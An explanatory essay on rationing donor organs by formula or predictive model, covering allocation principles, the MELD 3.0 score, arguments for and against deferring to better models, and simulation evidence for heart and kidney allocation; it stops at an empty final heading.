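# Rationing scarce medical resources by algorithm: the case for adopting a model that improves on existing rules, and the case against

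## How are scarce medical resources allocated now?

Allocating scarce medical resources means deciding who gets a treatment when there is too little for everyone it could help. Donor organs are the usual example, but intensive-care beds and vaccines also run short in epidemics. An allocation rule is any stated procedure for making this decision, such as a queue, a formula or a model. A model here is a formula that researchers have fitted to past patients' records to predict outcomes, and that an agency then uses to rank the people waiting (the candidates). Transplant agencies have ranked candidates with simple models for more than twenty years, and researchers can now build much larger ones. One argument for using these is that if a model would allocate better than the current rule, society as a whole does better by adopting it, and doctors should follow its ranking even when their own judgement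 differs. Whether this is right depends a good deal on which rule the model would replace.

### Why someone has to choose, and when

More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die every day because of the shortage, according to the federal figures in NPR's *Are you an organ donor?* (2026). American surgeons carried out just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal*. More spending would not by itself close this gap. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, the standard survey of the field, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) point out that money cannot replace a heart, and that a heart denied to one patient becomes available to another. Where money could raise supply, it would have to come out of some other service, which would then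 need to be rationed too.

When allocation is left to local discretion, someone still has to choose who gets treated. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated dialysis machines by prognosis, current health, social worth and dependants, and critics attacked them for favouring parents and churchgoers. In the early years of liver transplantation, each hospital team allocated the organs it retrieved. *The trials and tribulations of liver allocation* (Lee, Johnston and Oniscu, 2020) reports that, as demand rose, this system drew accusations of bias, arbitrary decisions, and tampering with waiting lists in return for donations.

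Rationing happens at three stages. First, doctors decide who enters the waiting list. In the UK, according to the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, a liver candidate must have a disease that a transplant will help, must be able to recover from the operation and look after themselves afterwards, and must be more likely to live five years with a transplant than without one. Patients who don't meet these criteria are never ranked. Persad and colleagues add that doctors have sometimes quietly kept ill or old patients off lists that officially ran on waiting time.

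When an organ becomes available, the next step is to rank the candidates. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the transplant system, does this with a "match run". OPTN's *Calculate Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital* defines a match run as filtering the waiting list for compatibility with the donor and then ranking the candidates who remain.

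A high rank gets a patient an offer of an organ, but her doctors may still refuse it, which is why Lee and colleagues describe allocation schemes as "offering" systems. Transplant centres differ in how often they refuse offers. In the UK, once three centres have refused a liver, or five hours have passed, a fast-track procedure opens it to centres more willing to take risks. The Independent reported that many American centres refuse organs from older or sicker donors even when the medical criteria suggest a good match.

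A ranking model governs only the middle of the allocation process. Any new model has to improve on the whole current rule, which consists of the ranking formula, its exceptions, and the discretion doctors have before and after patients are ranked.

### The principles

Persad and colleagues examine eight simple principles for ranking patients. Liver allocation mostly argues about three ideas: need, utility and benefit.

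Rules based on need give the resource to the sickest patients first, where need means how soon or how probably a candidate will die without it. Emergency rooms work this way. So do most national liver transplant schemes, according to the British Liver Trust, which says people find need easy to understand and doctors can predict who is likely to die waiting. The obvious drawback is that the sickest patients may not live long after the operation.

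Persad and colleagues object more strongly to treating the sickest first. They argue that being the sickest person today is morally arbitrary when the shortage is permanent, because someone whose liver is failing slowly will be just as sick later and may by then be worse off. Treating the sickest first makes sense if another organ will arrive in time for the patient who was passed over, but under a lasting shortage, giving that patient an organ always means another patient goes without.

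Utility is how long doctors expect a candidate to live with the resource. Benefit is expected survival with it minus expected survival without it. Lee and colleagues use "utility" for the total life-years gained, which is closer to benefit as defined here. Allocating by either measure is a way of maximising some good, and the choice of good can change who is treated. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 years each. Maximising lives saved favours the three 70-year-olds, but maximising life-years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 to 30.

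Other principles ignore how much good the resource would do. A lottery gives every candidate the same chance. It is quick, needs little information, and is hard to rig. But it treats a patient who could gain 40 years of life the same as one who could gain four months.

The American Thoracic Society defended allocating intensive-care beds by waiting time as a natural lottery. Under this rule, doctors also need not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to a new arrival. Persad and colleagues reply that, in practice, queues favour people who find out early about treatment, travel easily and can put their names down at several hospitals. For livers, Lee and colleagues report that time on the waiting list did not correlate with the risk of dying on it, so a queue does little to protect the people in most danger.

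The argument for giving priority to the young is that someone who dies at 20 has had less life than someone who dies at 70. Critics usually call this ageist, and defenders usually reply that everyone now 65 was once 25, so over a lifetime the same person benefits from the rule when young and loses out when old. That reply is weaker for people who are already 65 when the rule begins, because they never had the priority themselves. Persad and colleagues reject strict youngest-first allocation because it would send most resources to infants. Their "complete lives system" gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. It combines a modified priority for the young with prognosis, number of lives saved and lotteries, and in public health emergencies it adds priority for people whose work saves others, such as staff who make vaccine.

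They conclude that no single principle is enough. They would drop two altogether, sickest-first and waiting time, both of which American organ allocation relied on heavily in 2009.

### One liver, three candidates

Allocating by need, utility or benefit can lead to very different decisions. In a hypothetical case, one liver is available, three candidates match it, and everyone accepts the same forecasts.

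| Candidate | Expected years without the liver | Expected years with it | Benefit | Total years lived by all three if this candidate gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 12 | 10 | 20.5 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 8 | 18.5 |

A rule based on need would give the liver to A, who has six months left to live. A rule based on utility would give it to C, who would live longest with it, and a rule based on benefit would give it to B, who would gain the most from it.

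The last column shows why people who care about the total years lived across society tend to favour benefit. Without the liver, the three patients would live a total of 10.5 years. Giving it to any one of them adds that person's benefit to the total, so ranking by benefit always produces the largest total for a single organ. Ranking by utility produces a smaller total here because C would have lived 8 of those 16 years anyway. A lottery would produce a total of 18 years on average, more than sickest-first but less than utility or benefit.

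The case for A still stands, because a total doesn't show who bears the loss, and A loses nearly everything if passed over. The case is stronger if a second liver is sure to arrive within the year. If A gets the first liver and B the second, both get a transplant, but if B goes first, A will probably die before the second arrives. Much of the disagreement over sickest-first is therefore about whether a second liver will arrive and whether a fourth candidate is already waiting for it.

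### A rule that is already a formula: MELD

Before 1997, US hospitals ranked liver transplant candidates by time on the waiting list and by whether they were in hospital. The next system used the Child-Turcotte-Pugh classification, which combined blood tests with a doctor's assessment of confusion and of fluid in the abdomen. Doctors could assess these two symptoms differently. In February 2002 the country switched to the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, or MELD, which uses laboratory values. Researchers had built MELD to predict survival after a procedure that relieves pressure in the veins of the liver, and then found that it also predicted death on the waiting list.

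The United States now uses the third version, MELD 3.0; OPTN's list of policy changes dates the switch to 13 July 2023. MELD scores were still the basis of liver priority in 2026, when OPTN's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) revised the figures behind the special scores that some candidates receive by exception. OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022) gives the formula for candidates who were adults when they joined the list:

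MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, creatinine rises as the kidneys fail, and albumin is a protein that the liver makes. OPTN sets limits on these inputs. It raises bilirubin, INR and creatinine values below 1.0 to 1.0 so that their logarithms are not negative. It caps creatinine at 3.0 and assigns that value to patients on regular dialysis. It also limits sodium to between 125 and 137 and albumin to between 1.5 and 3.5. The score, rounded to a whole number, ranges from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a higher risk of dying within 90 days on the list.

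Take a woman with bilirubin of 4.0 mg/dL, sodium of 132 mmol/L, an INR of 1.8, creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL and albumin of 2.8 g/dL. In the order of the formula, her terms are

1.33 + 6.32 + 4.10 − 1.66 + 5.34 + 4.52 + 1.30 − 0.52 + 6 ≈ 26.7

and her score is 27. A man with identical blood tests scores 25. The previous version, MELD-Na, had no term for sex or albumin and would have given either of them 25. It survives elsewhere: Saudi Arabia's transplant centre still defines priority by it in SCOT's *Liver Allocation Policy* (2025).

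MELD 3.0 was only slightly more accurate overall than MELD-Na. The review *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* gives a concordance of 0.869 for the new score and 0.862 for the old one, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing which of two patients will die sooner and 1 is always right. But a difference of two MELD points can move a patient past many others, and the change was mainly meant to help women, whom the old score had ranked too low.

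### Prediction and value choice

Every rule of this kind combines a prediction of how long a patient will live with or without the liver and a value choice about what should count. In the case of A, B and C, everyone agreed on all six forecasts and still had three defensible answers, so they disagreed only about the value choice. A wrong prediction can also change who should get the liver, even when everyone agrees on the value choice. Suppose everyone agrees to rank patients by benefit, but B would live 9 years with the liver, not the 12 that B's doctors predicted. B's benefit then drops to 7 years, and the liver should go to C.

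Data can correct a mistake like that one, but they cannot show that benefit matters more than need. Persad and colleagues write, "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." A doctor who says that a liver should go wherever the medical need is greatest is making a moral judgement, even if the language is clinical.

MELD's two parts are easy to distinguish. The equation predicts death within 90 days. Putting the people most likely to die first is a separate decision, which Cafarella (2022) calls the principle of medical urgency in *Improving Liver Allocation*, a briefing for OPTN's board. Reversing the order of the list would be a terrible policy, but it would not change the equation's accuracy.

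The 1.33 points for women mostly correct an error in the prediction. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, which made their kidneys look healthier than they were. Cafarella cites research in which women scored between 1 and 2.4 points below men with similar kidney function. Choosing to correct this disparity was still a value judgment, and the briefing lists others that the new score doesn't address, such as the difficulty of finding donor livers small enough for many women. The rule for adolescents also combines prediction with a value judgment. For candidates who joined the list between ages 12 and 17, the constant at the end of the formula is 7.33 instead of 6, so both boys and girls get the 1.33 points.

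American officials have also worked on a points scheme for allocating livers and intestines. Under the plan in OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines*, a candidate would receive points for medical urgency, biology, access to transplantation and how efficiently the organ could reach her. How many points each factor deserves is a moral question, and anyone could see the scheme's answer in its table of points. According to July 2025 committee minutes (OPTN, 2025), the federal agency that oversees OPTN had directed it to pause the work.

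### From the queue to machine learning

Allocation rules vary in how much they rely on prediction and where the predictions come from. A lottery or a simple queue uses none. The Child-Turcotte-Pugh classification uses a little, with a few categories and some room for the doctor's judgment. MELD is a regression model for which researchers chose a handful of measurements and the form of the equation, then estimated the weights from data. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which ranks candidates by predicted survival with a particular liver minus predicted survival without one, uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor.

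Machine learning, at the far end of the range, searches for the patterns that link measurements to outcomes. Researchers had to specify the term in MELD 3.0 that lets sodium and bilirubin modify each other's effect. A neural network can find thousands of such interactions without anyone specifying them, including some that no doctor had suspected and some that are only quirks of the hospital records. Nobody can check a large network's output the way a nurse with a calculator can check a MELD score in a couple of minutes.

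Moving along the scale changes the prediction without changing the value choice. A hospital could train a neural network to predict 90-day deaths and continue to treat the sickest first. It could also use a crude printed table to make forecasts for patients A, B and C, and give the liver to B.

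## What is the argument for deferring to a better model?

A better forecast can be a reason to change an allocation rule even for people who have no wish to change its aims. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. There are too few livers for everyone who needs one, so some allocation rule must decide who gets them.
2. The model does better than the current rule, by a measure that people accept.
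3. The model wrongs nobody whom the current rule does not already wrong.
4. Knowingly keeping a worse rule costs lives.
5. So the agency should adopt the model, and doctors should follow its ranking.

The last step relies on a moral principle, rarely stated, that a public body should not let patients die when it could save them without wronging anyone. Few people would reject it. The disputes are mostly about whether a real model does better than existing rules and wrongs nobody, and about how much "following" the model would require of doctors.

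In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) defend a cautious version of the argument for deferring to a better model. They argue that if AI can make forecasts and weigh factors more accurately and consistently than people can, that is one reason to let it allocate livers, and that nobody should use it if it can't. They call this a "pro tanto" reason, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it, and they do not go as far as recommending adoption.

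In *The ethical implications of Paul Meehl's work* (2005), Robyn Dawes made the much stronger claim that clinicians should use a statistical rule rather than intuition whenever one is available for a relevant prediction. Meehl was an American psychologist who began comparing statistical forecasts with clinicians' forecasts in the 1940s. Dawes also argued that anyone who modifies a rule should test the modification in the same way as the original, and that clinicians who assume without evidence that they can do better are behaving unethically.

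Dawes had in mind clinicians, who serve a client by making the best possible forecast for that client. When livers are scarce, though, a surgeon who accepts the best possible ranking may lose the liver that her own patient would have had. The duty Dawes describes therefore fits the agency, which is responsible to everyone on the list, better than it fits the surgeon.

### What the premises need

There are too few livers for everyone who needs one, so someone has to choose who gets them, and even critics of predictive algorithms accept this. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, think institutions should often refuse to make decisions about people by prediction. They treat transplants differently because thousands of patients have reasonable claims, decisions must be quick, and human judgement can't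 cope with the numbers. But a committee could also allocate livers case by case, so these reasons don't show that the rule has to be a formula. Defenders of the model have to show that a committee would get worse results.

The claim that the model does better is partly moral and partly empirical. People first have to agree on how to measure "better". Then someone has to compare the model with the current rule, including the exceptions doctors make, on patients whose records were not used to build the model.

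Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a general reason to expect statistical rules to beat intuition in such comparisons. Suppose 100 patients have identical records, and 70 of them will live for five years after a transplant. A forecaster has to give all 100 the same probability of survival, *p*, because nothing in the records tells them apart. One common measure of error, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting survival as 1 and death as 0. The average error for the group is

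0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*²

The average squared error is smallest when *p*, the predicted chance of survival, is 0.7, the group's actual survival rate. The error is then 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a doctor who gives everyone a 90% chance. To get the best score, a forecaster needs to know the survival rate for each group of similar patients, and the obvious way to estimate it is to count past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree to judge forecasts by their average score, the choice of measure determines the best forecast.

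The result holds only if the doctor and the model have the same data and future patients resemble past ones. Recht warns that populations change faster than people update their rules, and that medical risk scores can go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. An agency that adopts a model because it does better this year has to keep checking that it still does.

Deciding whether the model wrongs anyone takes moral judgment, but it also takes data on who gains and who loses. Any new ranking moves some patients down, and this does not necessarily wrong them. When MELD 3.0 gave women extra points, men lost only the priority they owed to an error in the old score. A patient has a stronger complaint if the model consistently scores people like her too low, or if using it deprives her of an explanation or hearing she had a right to.

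This premise is also very demanding, because it is false if the model wrongs a single patient whom the current rule would not, even if the current rule wrongs hundreds of others. A defender who wants to relax it has to weigh the wrong done to one person against the wrong done to another, which can't be done by counting survivors.

The claim that delay causes deaths also depends on the measure. In the earlier example of one liver and three candidates, all three are alive a year later if A gets the liver. If B gets it, A is dead within six months, although the three live 5.5 more years in total. Someone who defends a model by the life-years it gains should therefore also measure the harm from delay in life-years.

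### Three meanings of "deferring"

People who talk of deferring to a model can mean that:

- an agency should replace its current rule with the model;
- a doctor should follow the model's ranking even when she disagrees with it about a particular patient;
- everyone should let the model, or the people who built it, settle what counts as a good allocation.

The argument is strongest when an agency is deciding whether to replace the current rule, because the evidence and the decision are both about the whole waiting list. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 patients would be alive after five years under the current rule, and 730 under the model. The agency has a clear reason to choose the model for the next 1,000 patients, and it doesn't need to know in advance which of them will survive because of the change.

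A model that is better on average can still be wrong in most of the cases where doctors object, so a doctor who disagrees about one patient may have reason to override it. Suppose doctors object to 50 of the model's 1,000 decisions, with similar stakes in each. If they are right about 35 of them, the best policy is to adopt the model and allow overrides, but if they are right about only 15, they should follow the model.

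Recht retells Meehl's example of a table showing that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the table this week. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often their exceptions were right, and to ignore the exceptions if their record was worse than the table's. The case for always following the model therefore also depends on the premise that doctors' overrides do more harm than good.

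Studies of forecasting aren't enough to establish that premise. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this point about clinical practice guidelines. Psychologists have found that statistical rules consistently predict better than clinicians who use the same patient data. But they compared risk assessments, and doctors also have to choose a treatment, so the research doesn't show that forcing doctors to follow guidelines is better than letting them decide.

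Overriding the model to move a patient up the list calls for stronger evidence than overriding it to refuse an organ. A doctor who refuses a liver because it is a poor match for her patient doesn't change the order of the other candidates. But livers are scarce, so if she gets her patient moved up, someone else loses the liver, and she probably doesn't know whether that person also has special circumstances that the model has missed.

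The need for speed can also justify departing from the ranking. In *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making*, Ladin and Kulkarni discuss the American practice of allocating organs out of sequence. They see a tension between keeping to the national ranking and deciding quickly enough that an organ doesn't go unused. Doctors who strictly followed even an excellent ranking could waste livers by taking too long to place them.

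Members of the public also seem to distinguish adopting a model from always following it. When Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 British adults online, 69% found AI acceptable in liver allocation, but 87% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override it. The sample was small, and the researchers thought the answers were probably intuitive rather than considered.

Deferring to a model on what counts as good requires a different kind of premise, because this is a value choice and not a prediction. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe two ways of giving a model its values. Its builders can program them explicitly, for instance by giving urgency 70% of the weight and predicted survival 30%, or they can derive the weights by training the model on transplant committees' past decisions. Training on past decisions leaves the moral question to the old committees, biases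 included, rather than avoiding it. The agency would still have to program any change of policy explicitly.

Anyone who wants this kind of deference has to show that the model's builders, or the old committees, have the authority to choose values for everyone else. Defenders of algorithms don't need this kind of deference. Segal, in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?*, takes no side on which principle of justice is right, because society chooses the principle and the algorithm applies it. He also thinks that nobody should rely on algorithms to ration care until the technology has matured.

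### The old rule was a formula too

Defenders of adopting a better model say that hospitals already rank patients by numbers, so the common objection to a computer doing this applies to existing rules too. MELD is a formula, and Narayanan and colleagues note that the UK's previous system used a fairly simple score based on a few blood markers. The parity argument is that an objection that applies equally to the current rule gives no reason to keep it. A reader made this argument in a comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, pointing out that the old rule was also statistical and suggesting that they disliked the new one only because it had more variables.

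The parity argument works well against objections to using any formula. If reducing a patient to a number is degrading, MELD already does that. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, and that excluding qualitative data changes the nature of the decision. In American liver allocation, much of that change happened when MELD replaced a score that used doctors' assessments. Their objection still applies if the model would also take over the parts of the current rule that depend on people, such as exceptions.

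Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues found some support for parity in their survey. They told a random half of participants that a committee would allocate livers and the other half that AI would, then asked both groups about 13 factors, including urgency, age and past drinking. The groups largely agreed on which factors should count.

Whether a new rule differs in kind from the old one depends on what has changed. Complexity is a matter of degree, but a rule can become too complex for the people using it to check. Hospital staff can check a MELD score by hand, but Narayanan and colleagues consider the UK's Transplant Benefit Score too complex for doctors or patients to understand. Pointing out that MELD is also a formula doesn't answer a patient who complains that nobody at her hospital can check her score.

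A new rule can also predict more than the old one did. Predicting five-year survival instead of 90-day deaths is a difference of degree, but some models would also predict how patients will behave. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors may give patients lower priority because they are likely to drink excessively or not take their medication. A patient might accept a forecast about her liver but object to one about her conduct. She may be wrong to object, but hospitals' existing use of MELD doesn't show that she is.

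Unfamiliarity is a weaker objection. Doctors learn a rule's faults by using it, but they can be slow to correct those faults. American hospitals ranked patients by MELD scores for 21 years before switching to the version that gives women extra points.

Parity also creates a difficulty for the model's defenders. Much of the evidence for formulas, including the record cited in Bishop and Trout's *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (2002), compares them with human experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that even crude formulas that give every factor equal weight beat clinicians' intuition at predicting a numerical outcome from numerical data. If the current rule is already a formula, replacing it with a neural network requires evidence that the network predicts better than that formula, not just better than doctors.

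### Treating like cases alike

A fixed formula gives two patients with the same data the same score, whoever their doctors are. Segal regards this as a matter of justice. He imagines two patients in an emergency department who both need a CT scan, one with a suspected stroke and the other with a suspected brain bleed after a road accident. The rule is to treat the most urgent case first, but doctors may disagree about which case that is, and each may exaggerate how ill their own patient is. Segal attributes this to doctors' duty and attachment to their own patients rather than to bad character, and an algorithm has no patients of its own to favour.

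Consistency is a reason to follow the model as well as to adopt it, because overrides let advocacy influence decisions again, and appeals can too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* describes wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers wrongly raise the grades, appeals increase the total number of errors. Persistent families or well-connected surgeons could similarly distort a transplant list.

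But consistency is worth much less without accuracy. A model that underestimates one group of patients will do so at every hospital, whereas different doctors' mistakes may partly cancel out. A model also treats patients as alike when their recorded data match, even if they differ in an important way that nobody recorded.

### Delay and the burden of proof

If a model would avert 30 deaths a year, then for every year of consultation and testing, 30 people die whom it would have saved. *Voices in the Code*, a book recommended by Narayanan and colleagues, describes the design of an American kidney-matching algorithm with public participation. The process took a decade, and a far worse system stayed in place meanwhile. But Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reports that public input produced more agreement on a fair process, although legal and political authorities limited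 what it could achieve.

Whether an agency should wait depends on what might be wrong with the model and how soon anyone would notice. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model would avert 30 deaths a year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault and would cause 40 extra deaths a year. Suppose also that a one-year review would certainly find any fault. Waiting for the review would lose an expected 24 lives (80% of 30). If a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for five years, the review would save an expected 40 lives (20% of 200), so the agency should wait. If staff would notice the fault and withdraw the model after two years, the review would save only 16 (20% of 80), so the agency should start at once. Corrections can be slow. The UK began using its benefit score in 2018 and corrected a bias against cancer patients in 2022, according to Narayanan and colleagues.

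Waiting also means keeping the current rule, and its defenders should have to justify it as the default. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), a Regulatory Review piece discussing an article by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, argues that there is no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless the machine errors are irremediable in a way that the human ones are not. The same reasoning applies to a choice between an old formula and a new model.

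One way to test the preference for keeping the current rule is to imagine that the model had been in force for 20 years and someone proposed replacing it with the current rule. If nobody would accept the extra deaths, support for the current rule may be little more than habit. Some reasons for caution apply whichever rule is in place. Switching takes money and attention. Patients may have made plans on the assumption that the rule would stay the same, for example by turning down a riskier liver. And any replacement may have faults that nobody has found yet.

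It is reasonable to ask the model's defenders to make their case first, since they want the change and usually know most about the model. They should show that it does better than the existing rules on the agency's chosen measure. Once they have, opponents should be able to say whom the model would wrong and how, not just that it might be unfair. That demand is fair only if the agency publishes enough about the model for outsiders to find out.

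Requiring individual doctors to follow a model needs further justification. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that duties to adopt or rely on AI arise only when institutions have endorsed it and doctors have enough information about it to make informed judgements in context. On this view, a surgeon who ignores a model is not negligent merely because the model does better on average.

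## Have models done better than the rules they would replace?

For organs, most of the evidence comes from computer simulations, in which researchers replay past years under a different rule. Outside transplantation, some evidence comes from real use. Greece used a model to ration COVID-19 tests in 2020, and Sierra Leone uses one to distribute free medicines.

### Replaying the past under a new rule

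Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, built a simulator from American transplant records going back to 1987. The current US rule for hearts dates from 2018. It sorts candidates into tiers by urgency, blood type and distance from the donor, and within a tier the person who has waited longest comes first. To compare this with other rules, the researchers began by fitting three models:

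- an offer-acceptance model, fitted to 756,299 past offers, which predicts whether a hospital will accept a particular heart for a particular patient;
- a graft-survival model, fitted to 60,055 transplants, which predicts how long a transplanted heart will keep working;
- a waiting-list model, fitted to 120,282 candidates, which predicts how long someone will live without a transplant.

They then replayed the arrival of real donors and candidates. Each time a heart became available, the rule being tested ranked the compatible candidates, and the simulator offered the heart to the top one. The acceptance model gave the probability that the candidate's hospital would accept it. If the hospital declined, the offer went to the next candidate. Candidates who received a heart left the list, new candidates joined, and some died waiting. At the end, the researchers added up the predicted benefit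 of every transplant and compared the totals for different rules with the same donors.

In *Development and Validation of an Optimized Prediction of Mortality for Candidates Awaiting Liver Transplantation* (2019), Bertsimas, Kung and colleagues used decision trees to predict which liver candidates would die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. When they simulated ranking candidates by this model instead of MELD, about 418 fewer people died each year. The United States nevertheless adopted MELD 3.0 instead of this model.

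The two survival models for hearts are Cox regressions, a standard method that can use incomplete records. Many recipients in the registry are still alive, so researchers know only that they have lived at least a certain time. Cox regression starts from a baseline survival curve, S₀(t), and raises it to a power that depends on the characteristics of the patient and donor:

S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(θ·x)

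Here x is the list of characteristics and θ the weights that the researchers estimate from past cases. Suppose a heart has a 50% chance of lasting ten years in a baseline patient, and another patient's characteristics make exp(θ·x) equal to 1.5. The heart's chance of lasting ten years in the second patient is 0.5 to the power 1.5, or about 35%. Anagnostides and colleagues used the median as their forecast, the time at which the predicted chance falls to 50%.

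These forecasts are not very accurate. The waiting-list model had a concordance of 0.726 and the graft-survival model 0.600, where guessing would score 0.5. The researchers say that the best published models for this task do about as well, and that the registry lacks information that may matter, such as a patient's social circumstances.

### The outcome nobody observes

Even a perfect registry would not show whether a predicted benefit was right, because nobody both receives a heart and goes without one. Suppose the model predicts that a woman will live 12 years with a transplant and 2 without. She gets the heart and lives 11 years. The transplant gave her 9 more years if she would have died after 2 without it, but only 3 more if she would have lived for 8, and her records would look the same either way.

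Researchers estimate how long a recipient would have lived without a transplant from the outcomes of similar patients who did not get a heart. This works if the records capture every important reason why one patient got a heart and the other did not. Suppose surgeons turn down hearts for patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty. The patients left waiting will then be frailer than their records indicate and will die sooner. A model fitted to their outcomes will underestimate how long a sturdier patient would live without a transplant, and so will overestimate her benefit from one.

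Simulation adds a further difficulty because a candidate who received a heart in real life may be passed over in the simulation, and no records show how her illness would have progressed without the transplant. Anagnostides and colleagues assumed that such patients stay stable for the rest of the simulated period, which makes any rule that keeps very sick people waiting look better than it should.

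The scoring is also circular, because the new rule picks the candidate with the highest predicted benefit and the simulator then scores that choice by the same prediction. Suppose two candidates would each really gain 5 years, and the forecast for each is equally likely to be 2 years too high or 2 years too low. Three times in four, at least one forecast will be 7 years, and the rule will pick that person. The average predicted benefit of its choices is therefore 6 years, against 5 for a random choice, so the simulation would show a gain of one year per transplant where there is none. The less accurate the forecasts, the more of the simulated gain may be illusory, and with a concordance of 0.600, much of it could be.

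### Hearts: large gains on paper

In simulations by Anagnostides and colleagues, giving each heart to the candidate with the highest predicted benefit gained 4,599 life-years over the first three months of 2019, 51% more than the 3,052 gained under the current rule. The researchers acknowledge that the current rule is meant more to prevent deaths on the waiting list, so part of the difference comes from judging it by life-years gained.

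They also tried two smaller changes. One was to keep the current tiers but cancel any transplant that the model expected to shorten the patient's life. This alone raised the total to 3,820. The other was to rank candidates within a tier by predicted benefit instead of waiting time. With both changes the total was 4,347, about 84% of the way from the current rule's total to the new one's. If the simulation is right, the United States could get most of the gain and still put urgent patients first.

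But the gain from cancelling transplants depends heavily on the weakest of the forecasts. Surgeons actually accepted hearts for such patients, presumably because they expected the transplants to extend the patients' lives. Some surgeons may have been wrong, or the model may have lacked something they could see at the bedside.

A rule that always picks the highest immediate benefit can also waste later organs. A patient with blood type AB can take a heart from any donor, but a patient with type O needs a type O heart. If a type O heart goes to the AB patient because she would gain slightly more, and the next donor is type A, the type O patient can't use the second heart. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this mistake yields a total benefit of 10 when 19 was possible.

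To avoid such mistakes, they first had a program work out the best allocation for a past period, using a full record of which donors would arrive. They then trained a neural network to make the same choices without information about future donors. The network adjusts each candidate's predicted benefit for how easily that candidate could get a different heart later. They trained it on reshuffled records from January to March 2019 and tested it on the real sequence of donors and patients from April to December.

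| Rule | Average life-years gained per month |
|---|---|
| Current rule | 1,422 |
| Proposed points score, with weights that the researchers fitted | 2,354 |
| Highest predicted benefit | 3,280 |
| Predicted benefit, adjusted by the neural network | 3,302 |
| Perfect knowledge of future donors | 3,475 |

The network added only 22 life-years a month to what the simple rule achieved, or 0.7%. Nearly all of the improvement came from ranking patients by predicted benefit, which was estimated with Cox regressions, a method from 1972. In this simulation, at least, the case for a new rule hardly depends on the neural network. Death rates on the waiting list were also broadly similar under all the rules, so someone who cares mainly about preventing those deaths would have much less reason to prefer one rule over another.

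The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Both heart papers simulated the highest-benefit rule for the same nine months of 2019, with the same distance limit and every offer accepted. The earlier paper's monthly figures average 1,954 life-years, and the later paper's average 3,280, about two-thirds more. The earlier paper used median survival and the later refers to expected survival, which may explain some of the difference. Because the results differ this much between two papers from the same research group, neither figure is a safe estimate of how many years patients would gain.

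### Kidneys: two recipients, one donor

Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants*, relied less on simulated outcomes by comparing pairs of real transplants. Most deceased donors give two kidneys, which usually go to two different people. The researchers asked whether a model could predict, from what doctors knew before the operations, which recipient's kidney would last longer. Because both kidneys come from the same donor, differences in donor quality can't help the model.

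The study's data covered 111,518 kidney transplants between 2000 and 2016, two from each of 55,759 donors. Only 11,952 of these pairs, about a fifth, were usable, because the records for the others did not show which kidney lasted longer. Five models, ranging from a regression to neural networks, each correctly picked the recipient with the longer-lasting kidney about 60% of the time. Always choosing the older recipient was right 57% of the time.

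Compared with choosing between the two recipients at random, the models added about 2 years of kidney function per transplant, and choosing the older recipient added 1.6. The researchers measured how long the kidney worked and did not count a patient's death with a working kidney as a failure. A rule that favours older recipients can therefore do well on this measure without adding as many years of life.

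Matsuura and colleagues calculate that a gain of 1.5 to 2.5 years per transplant would add 31,500 to 52,500 years of kidney function across the United States each year. That is probably much too optimistic. They measured the gain only in pairs where at least one kidney had already failed, and they had to estimate how long many of the surviving kidneys would last. They also warn that the gain is relative to a random choice and would likely be smaller relative to the current rule, which already takes some account of expected survival. The test also doesn't cover how long either patient would have lived without a transplant, which is needed to calculate the full benefit.

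The models also selected some racial groups more often than others. They selected Black recipients in 30% to 32% of the pairs that included them and White recipients in 63% to 65%, whereas random choice would select each group half the time. Transplanted kidneys have on average failed sooner in Black recipients, so a rule that follows the forecasts would give Black patients fewer kidneys.

### What happened in real use

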